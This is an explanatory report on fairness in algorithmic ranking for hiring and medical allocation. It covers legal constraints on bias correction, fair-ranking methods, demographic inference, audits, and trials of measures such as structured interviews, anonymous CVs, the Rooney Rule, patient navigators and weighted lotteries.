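A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act bars US hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI models and paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left these requirements in place.

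A hospital that searched its software this way would have found the race-adjusted kidney formula. It could have missed the algorithm that predicted patients' costs, because that algorithm did not use race. The general ban on discrimination covers both, but finding the second algorithm's bias requires comparing equally ill patients of different races, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and the duty to search doesn't require that comparison. The agency that enforces the rule answers to the administration that has turned away from disparate impact, so hospitals probably face little pressure to look further.

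### Rules that pull against each other

Data protection law may also limit how a company can correct a ranking. European law generally bars companies from processing information about ethnicity, health or religion, but not about sex or age. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, under strict safeguards. This exception helps a vendor that is testing a model, but it is less clear that it would let an employer run FA\*IR by ethnicity on every vacancy, because the software needs to know each candidate's group.

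*Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) explains that American lenders face a similar problem. Federal law forbids them to discriminate but largely stops them from collecting the data they would need to check whether they do.

The second kind of law restricts the correction. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. Lawyers can dispute whether a ranking of CVs is such a test, but moving someone up because she is a woman looks much like adjusting her score. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim, so a man the software moved down could sue on the same terms as anyone else.

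European law leaves employers more room, allowing them to prefer the under-represented sex when two candidates are equally qualified, provided they still consider each case individually. Det-Greedy goes beyond that when it ranks a lower-scoring candidate above a higher-scoring one, unless the difference is too small to show who is better qualified. Many differences may be that small, because hiring scores predict performance poorly, but an employer using this defence would have to argue in court that its own scores are unreliable.

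A company usually faces less legal risk if it changes the model for everyone, by choosing a better target variable or dropping a criterion that the job doesn't need. It can also correct the training data and then rank real applicants without knowing their sex. *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, by Rus, Yates and de Rijke, tested three methods of this kind on two sets of profiles and compared them with FA\*IR.

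| Share of the top ten from the protected gender | Profiles from the job site XING | Online biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30% | 20% |
| Corrected training data, weakest method | 30% | 22% |
| Corrected training data, strongest method | 32% | 27% |
| FA\*IR with a 50% target | 38% | 33% |

The legally safer methods had less effect, and the one that reached 27% also reduced a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.86 to 0.52. FA\*IR scored 0.98 on that measure.

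### Guessing who belongs to a group

Companies that lack demographic data sometimes guess it from names or photographs, as LinkedIn did with gender. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested how wrong guesses affect a ranking in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*. They used the variant of LinkedIn's algorithm that can reorder people it has already placed, first on invented populations and then on real lists, including one of 3,251 chess players. Their five guessing programs tended to mistake members of minorities for White people.

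The more mistakes a program made, the less fair the corrected list became. For the chess players, every list based on guesses was much less fair than one based on players' stated gender and their race as human raters perceived it, and one was even less fair than the uncorrected list. Wrong guesses also created new disadvantages for some groups. The usual measure of ranking quality stayed about the same throughout, so a company that tracked only that measure would miss these problems.

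An invented example helps explain why a modest number of errors can do so much damage. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and a biased model scores every man above every woman. With correct data and a 50% target, Det-Greedy would put ten women in the top 20. Now suppose the company guesses sex from names and gets 90 of the men right but only 60 of the women. It counts 70 applicants as women, ten of whom are men, and so sets a target of 35%, or seven of the top 20. Those places go to the highest-scoring applicants labelled as women, who are all men. The company's records therefore show seven women in the top 20 when there are none.

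Real errors and biases are rarely so extreme. In experiments by Olulana and colleagues, using a fairness-aware model with guessed gender data worked better than ignoring the missing data, as long as no more than about 10% of the guesses were wrong. Reordering a finished list was also less affected by errors than building fairness into the scoring model. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed data unless the guesses are extremely accurate. The two studies agree fairly well, and both imply that a company should measure its error rate for each group before relying on guesses.

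Auditors can avoid the problem of not knowing which group each applicant belongs to by writing the applications themselves. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to write CVs for 100 invented candidates, then added signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence without changing the qualifications. In their demonstration, the changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance, but two measures based on the order of the list gave borderline results.

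This kind of audit can cover age and disability, which New York's leaves out. But one of the borderline results was for the neutral version of the CVs, which suggests that the test picks up some noise as well as bias. The test can also miss bias that works through correlated details, such as career breaks.

### Do audits change systems or protect them?

Critics of audits worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak test to advertise its software as fair. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based only on test data marked every result green. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit from it with a failing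 result.

The best evidence that outside tests can improve software comes from face analysis. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three companies' gender-recognition programs, which made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17 to 31 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This difference makes it likely that the publicity mattered, though five companies are too few to be sure.

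Pressure has changed hiring software too. HireVue, which scores video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. A privacy group had complained to federal regulators, and researchers had questioned whether facial expressions reveal anything about ability. HireVue said facial analysis had added little to its predictions. It continued to score what applicants said.

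Buolamwini and her colleagues could buy access to the software, choose their own test and name the companies that did badly. In New York, the employer chooses the auditor, may supply the data and can often decide that it needs no audit. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or vendor beyond its fee for the audit, but it still wants to be hired again. Bills in the state legislature would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not publish, but those records may not include the applicants' ages, as Mobley's lawyers found.

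## Which non-technical measures have been tested?

Applicants can sue for an employer's records or for damages, but the employer still has to find a better way of choosing people. Many of the best-known proposals don't change the score. Employers can ask every candidate the same questions or hide applicants' names, and hospitals can pay someone to guide patients through a transplant evaluation. Researchers have run trials of several of these measures, and some had much smaller effects than their supporters had hoped.

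### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer marks each answer against a scale written in advance. This makes candidates easier to compare and leaves the interviewer less room to favour people she enjoys talking to.

The main evidence comes from decades of studies that compared candidates' results with their later performance at work. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that earlier summaries had exaggerated how well most selection methods work. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its staff all have similar scores, which makes a good test look weak. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards. The usual adjustment came from studies that had tested applicants before hiring.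 But about 80% of the studies had tested existing staff, whom firms had mostly chosen by other means, so the adjustment was too large for those studies.

The table gives some of the old and new estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers. A correlation of 0 means a method predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column shows the average gap between White and Black candidates' scores, in standard deviations.

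| Method | Correlation, 1998 estimate | Correlation, 2022 estimate | White-Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Of two random candidates, the one who scores higher in a structured interview is the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview, assuming scores and performance both follow bell curves. Years of experience, which many ranking systems reward, barely predict job performance.

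Structured interviews also harm racial balance less than most alternatives, as Huffcutt and Murphy point out in *Structured interviews*. Given the gaps in the table, an employer that passes the top half of its White candidates would pass about 41% of Black candidates after a structured interview, a ratio of 0.82, but only 21% after a cognitive test. If it passed only the top tenth of White candidates, even the structured interview's ratio would fall to 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold.

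Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking of methods "flawed and misleading" because some differences between methods may reflect how each study chose its participants. This objection matters most for the comparison with cognitive tests. Structured interviews outperform unstructured ones in both the old and new estimates.

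Results also vary widely between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, Sackett and colleagues expect a structured interview's correlation with job performance to be below 0.18, which is no better than that of an average unstructured interview. An employer therefore has to write good questions and use statistics to check the scores against later performance.

### Interviewing more people

Interviews can help only applicants who rank high enough to get one. Software that conducts interviews could remove that limit, and two large experiments have examined what happens when it does.

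In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, the main comparison covered 53,660 applicants, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive.

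The human interviewers also had a script, according to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Henkel and Jabarian, 2025). The AI's interviews were more consistent, so part of the gain may have come from the AI following the structure more reliably. However, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

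Recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions without an interviewer, are less promising. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps. About 85% continued when there was no interview, compared with about 68% when the next step was a live online interview (a group of only 94 people) and about 40% when it was a recorded one. Recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. A separate experiment suggested that people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition.

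In the same study, a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same recordings, and the AI's shortlists had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from under-represented racial groups. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced how they scored the rest. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job a year later and how senior it was. But other employers decided who got those jobs, so the result doesn't establish that the AI identified the best workers.

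An employer that counted only the women on its shortlist could report progress while losing women at the interview stage. In the *Better Together* experiments, only 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed an AI interview.

### Anonymous applications

Recruiters can't react to a name they don't see. The best-known trial of anonymous applications nevertheless had the opposite of its intended effect.

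France's public employment service invited firms with vacancies to take part in an experiment, then randomly sent the volunteers either ordinary or anonymous CVs. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that firms sent anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms sent ordinary ones.

One reason is that the firms had volunteered. Employers who join such a programme may already treat minority candidates well, and some may want to favour them. *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* (2018), from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy trials, suggests that anonymity hindered firms that wanted to help people from poor neighbourhoods.

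The other reason is that recruiters interpret a weakness in light of a person's background. Suppose a recruiter interviews anyone with at least 60 points and deducts 10 for a long period of unemployment, but only 5 if she sees that the applicant comes from a district with few jobs. An applicant from such a district who starts with 65 points would get an interview with an ordinary CV but not with an anonymous one, because it hides the district.

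The trial doesn't show how anonymity would affect employers who discriminate, because they could decline to join. A pilot in Helsinki provides better evidence on this. The city made hiring anonymous for some job titles and not others, and *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* reports that it then hired more applicants with foreign names. Their jobs lasted as long and paid as much, so there was no sign that the city had made worse hires. Announcing the policy also attracted more applications, mainly from women. When the city later made anonymous hiring optional, the managers who chose it differed from those who didn't, and the same problem probably distorted the French results. A comparison between job titles is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but together the two studies suggest that an employer should either make anonymity compulsory or not use it at all.

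Anonymity may work best where evaluators can judge the work by itself. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment with papers submitted to a large academic conference. Hiding authors' names eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers and reduced the advantage of prestigious institutions. Reviewers' scores still predicted later citations. A CV, by contrast, mostly describes the person. Fabris and colleagues note that the languages someone speaks can indicate a migration background, and removing them from a CV would also hide a useful skill.

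Jobindex already hides names and gender from its recruiters, but women there were still less likely than men to be contacted. An employer that hides such details should keep them in a separate file so that it can check the results. Rejection may also hurt more when an applicant can't blame it on prejudice.

### Diverse-shortlist rules

The National Football League, the top American football league, has required teams since 2003 to interview at least one minority candidate for every head coach vacancy. Many companies have copied this "Rooney Rule". It resembles a fairness constraint, but people can apply it without software.

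Opponents worry that such a rule replaces strong finalists with weaker ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), worked out when it instead improves the employer's own choice. In their model, a committee picks the finalists it thinks have the most potential. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, but the committee divides every minority applicant's potential by a number β, which is greater than 1. The chance that an applicant's potential is at least t is

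t^−(1+δ), for t of 1 or more

so most people are ordinary and a few are exceptional. A smaller δ means more exceptional people.

The rule changes nothing if the committee already has a minority finalist. Otherwise, the committee must replace its lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority applicant. The employer gains on average if

expected potential of the person brought in ÷ expected potential of the person replaced > 1

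The table gives this ratio for a large pool with δ = 1, calculated from the model.

| Committee divides minority applicants' potential by | Two finalists, groups equal in size | Two finalists, one minority applicant for every four others | Five finalists, one for every four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.26 |

The rule leaves the employer worse off in all three cases when bias is mild, but better off when bias is strong, unless there are few minority applicants and only two finalists. In that case, shown in the middle column, the ratio would stay below 1 however biased the committee was, because the second-best majority applicant, drawn from a group four times as large, is usually very good. With five finalists, the rule helps under strong bias because it displaces only the fifth choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that adding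 finalists never turns a helpful rule into a harmful one.

An employer can't find β directly in its records, although the model offers a way to estimate it from past hiring decisions. The model also doesn't cover what happens after the interview, when a biased committee can still reject the extra finalist and hire someone else.

Evidence from the NFL is mixed on whether that happens. *"Soft" affirmative action in the National Football League* (Oxford University Press, 2016) describes a study that compared head coaches with two groups the Rooney Rule didn't cover, the coordinators who work under them and head coaches of college teams. Relative to those groups, minority candidates became 19% to 21% more likely to fill a head coach vacancy after the rule began. But Chris Rider, who analysed the careers of more than 1,200 NFL coaches from 1985 to 2012, said "We can't say the Rooney Rule has made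 any difference" (Georgetown McDonough School of Business, *Research Finds Diversity Challenges in Hiring NFL Head Coaches*).

The two analyses address different questions, and neither can be precise because the league fills only a handful of these jobs each year. Later work on coaches' careers suggests that the rule applies at the wrong stage. GW School of Business reports that White coaches were no more likely than others in the same position to become head coaches, but were nearly twice as likely to become coordinators, the usual step before head coach. The gap in promotions to coordinator existed before and after the rule.

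In 2020, the NFL began requiring teams to interview two minority candidates for head coach jobs, as *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) notes. Yet only three of the league's 32 teams had Black head coaches in 2026, according to Herring's *Here Are All The Black NFL Head Coaches In 2026*. More than 20 coaches described problems with the rule to reporters for *'I don't want to be the Rooney'* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026). The title refers to one risk of any such rule, that a candidate will interview for a job the team has already decided to give to someone else.

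A diverse shortlist can also fail to make hiring more diverse even when no one is prejudiced. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, consider an employer whose applicants are 30% women and whose software must shortlist equal numbers of men and women. To fill the women's half, the software has to accept lower scores from women. If the manager judges people just as the software does, she will place most of those women below the men, and 30% of her hires will be women, the same share as without the rule. If her judgements are unrelated to the software's, the share will be 50%, and real cases fall between these two figures.

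Simulations with nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms matched this prediction. Equal shortlists sometimes made almost no difference to who was hired, and they had the least effect where the software and the managers rated candidates similarly. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose software that looks for candidates whom the manager would probably overlook but would rate well after meeting them. In the simulations, this led to more women being hired with little loss of quality. No employer is known to have tried it in real hiring. An employer might get part of the benefit more simply by following the CV screen with a structured interview that measures something else.

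Training managers may also help. In a large experiment at a global telecommunications and engineering firm, Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*) found that training led managers to shortlist more women and more applicants from other countries. It also increased hiring of applicants from other countries, but they report no such increase for women, so shortlisting more women again did not guarantee that more were hired.

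### Patient navigators

Many people referred for a kidney transplant drop out before a hospital registers them. A patient navigator helps patients through the evaluation by booking appointments, explaining letters and tracking down missing results.

In 2012, Sullivan and colleagues published an encouraging early trial of navigators in 23 dialysis clinics in Ohio. The navigators had received transplants and met patients regularly during dialysis. Over two years, patients with a navigator completed an average of 3.5 steps towards a transplant, compared with 1.6 for patients without one. In 2018, the same team reported a larger trial in 40 clinics, in which navigators made no significant difference to first visits to a transplant centre, places on the waiting list or transplants.

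In another trial published in 2018, Basu and colleagues tested a navigator at a transplant centre in Atlanta. Of the 401 patients, 32% of those with a navigator joined the waiting list, compared with 26% of those without. With so few patients, the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about 3 percentage points to an increase of about 15. After the first 500 days, patients with a navigator were about three times as likely to join the list as those without, so such help may take a long time to work. A longer trial would need to confirm this.

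These results resemble those of the Camden programme, which helped more patients see a doctor but didn't keep them out of hospital. A navigator can arrange an appointment but can't shorten a hospital's queue or make a sick patient fit for surgery.

Navigators may be better suited to a narrower task. Obayemi and colleagues want navigators to help Black kidney patients find the old test results that would restore lost waiting time, perhaps with a written script for phoning former clinics. A single result can add years of priority without the patient having to do anything further. Nobody has published a trial of this. Hospitals would also need software to identify patients whose records are missing. If there were too few navigators, hospitals would have to rank the patients who needed one.

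### Weighted lotteries

A hospital that can't tell who would benefit most from a scarce drug can hold a lottery that gives some patients a better chance than others. UPMC, a hospital system based in Pittsburgh, held one between December 2021 and February 2022. It had 450 doses of an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems against Covid-19, and 10,834 eligible patients. Patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods had twice the odds of being picked as everyone else.

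McCreary and colleagues (2023) compared UPMC's weighted lottery with 10,000 simulated lotteries without weights. People from deprived neighbourhoods received 29.1% of the offers, compared with 16.6% in the simulations. Black patients received 9.1%, compared with 7.1% in the simulations. UPMC did not use race in the lottery, which reduces the legal risk.

But only three of the 41 Black patients who were offered the drug received it, compared with 118 of the 402 White patients. The weighting produced about nine extra offers to Black patients, which at that rate of uptake would have led to less than one extra dose. Help with getting to the clinic, or a call from a trusted doctor, might have done more than the weighting to get the drug to Black patients.

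The comparison with simulations is sound for the offers, since the arithmetic of a lottery is well understood, but it can't show whether a lottery protects people's health better than a ranking. Where doctors can predict who will die without treatment, as they often can with liver disease, some people whom a ranking would save will die under a lottery.

### Adding places

The most direct remedy when too few places are shared unfairly is to create more places. In a European trial published in 2018, Nasralla and colleagues tested a way to make more donated livers usable. They randomly assigned livers to the usual storage on ice or to a machine that pumped warm blood through them. Surgeons discarded 32 of the 133 livers assigned to ice and 16 of the 137 assigned to the machine. The machine led to about 16% more transplants per donated liver, and patients' survival was similar in the two groups.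 This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most fairness measures, but the machines are expensive and hospitals need trained staff to run them.

Extra places normally go to whoever is next in the ranking. If a health system ranks patients by predicted cost, adding places will help patients with higher predicted costs first. Expansion reduces the number of people a biased score excludes, but someone still has to correct the score. Extra places also help only if the service works.

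Employers have fewer options, since they won't hire more people than they need just to be fair to lower-ranked candidates. They can, however, interview more people or show recruiters a shorter list with fuller profiles. In one experiment, participants shown this kind of list looked further down it.

### Helping to set the rules

People affected by a ranking have sometimes changed it after it was already in use. In the dispute over the race-adjusted kidney formula, two professional organisations consulted 97 experts and patients before recommending a formula without race. OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee then helped propose the rule that restored waiting time to thousands of people. Families and doctors also won higher priority for children who need hearts. In these cases, it is hard to separate the influence of patients from that of the professionals who agreed with them. The 2015 warning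 about young liver patients had no visible effect.

Consultation often comes too late to shape the first version of a policy. In March 2020, the University of California began drafting rules for rationing life support if Covid-19 overwhelmed its hospitals. From May to September that year, Buhr, Huynh and colleagues surveyed 1,545 people about the rules, as reported in *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* (2024). Overall, their answers had 76% agreement with the policy on the researchers' scale. They disagreed most on how to carry it out. Health workers were more willing than the public to move life support from one patient to another with a better chance, rating the idea 6.4 out of 10 compared with the public's 5.4.

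The survey asked people to react to a policy that others had written, which gave them less influence than helping to draft it would have. Respondents were also unrepresentative, as 86% had a university degree and 5% were Black. Black and Hispanic respondents agreed with the policy less than others did, so an average approval score can hide the objections of the people most at risk. Several respondents wrote that patients and staff should draw up such rules together.

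There is no well-documented case of job applicants changing a ranking this way. Applicants compete with each other and never meet, whereas patients on a waiting list share an interest for years and have charities to speak for them.

### Explanations and appeals

Few people use a right to appeal, even when they would probably win. In 2023, American insurers that run private Medicare plans refused about 3.2 million requests for treatment approval. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of those they reconsidered. These decisions were about single treatments, not places in a ranking. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many of those who did not appeal probably had a good case too.

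Britain's National Appeals Panel for liver patients hears only about 15 cases a year, all submitted by doctors. The new rights for job applicants in Europe and Colorado don't apply until 2027, so there are no figures yet on how many people use them.

The limited evidence from hiring is mostly about how applicants feel. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their rejection by an AI. An employer could earn that goodwill even if the manager approved every rejection. To learn whether reviews correct mistakes, researchers would have to count how many rejections managers reverse and track how the reinstated candidates fare.

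An appeal also needs technical support, because the reviewer must be able to see the data and the model version behind a score, and to recalculate the score after correcting an error. If only confident or well-advised people appeal, the employer or hospital should also look for others affected by the same error and correct their scores without waiting for them to appeal.

### The measures compared

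| Measure | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | Vague, inconsistent judgements | Strong for predicting performance, moderate for reducing racial gaps | Staff time; recorded versions put applicants off |
| Anonymous applications | Prejudice triggered by names | Mixed: harmful in a French trial of volunteers, helpful in Helsinki | Hides context that can help disadvantaged applicants |
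| Diverse-shortlist rules | Shortlists that leave a group out | Mixed for hiring; clear in theory about when they help | Token interviews; little effect if managers share the software's tastes |
| Patient navigators | Patients who drop out before registration | Randomised trials, with no significant effect on waiting lists in the larger ones | Wages; can't remove medical or financial barriers |
| Weighted lotteries | Unequal chances of a scarce treatment | Good for who gets offers, weak for who gets treated | Ignores differences in benefit |
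| Added places | Scarcity | Strong for preserving donated livers; otherwise depends on the service | Expensive; a biased score still decides who gains |
| Participation in setting rules | Aims that ignore the people affected | A few cases, no trials | Slow; may attract unrepresentative people |
| Explanations and appeals | Errors in individual cases | Weak: few people appeal, and hiring studies measure reactions | Staff time; favours people who know how to complain |
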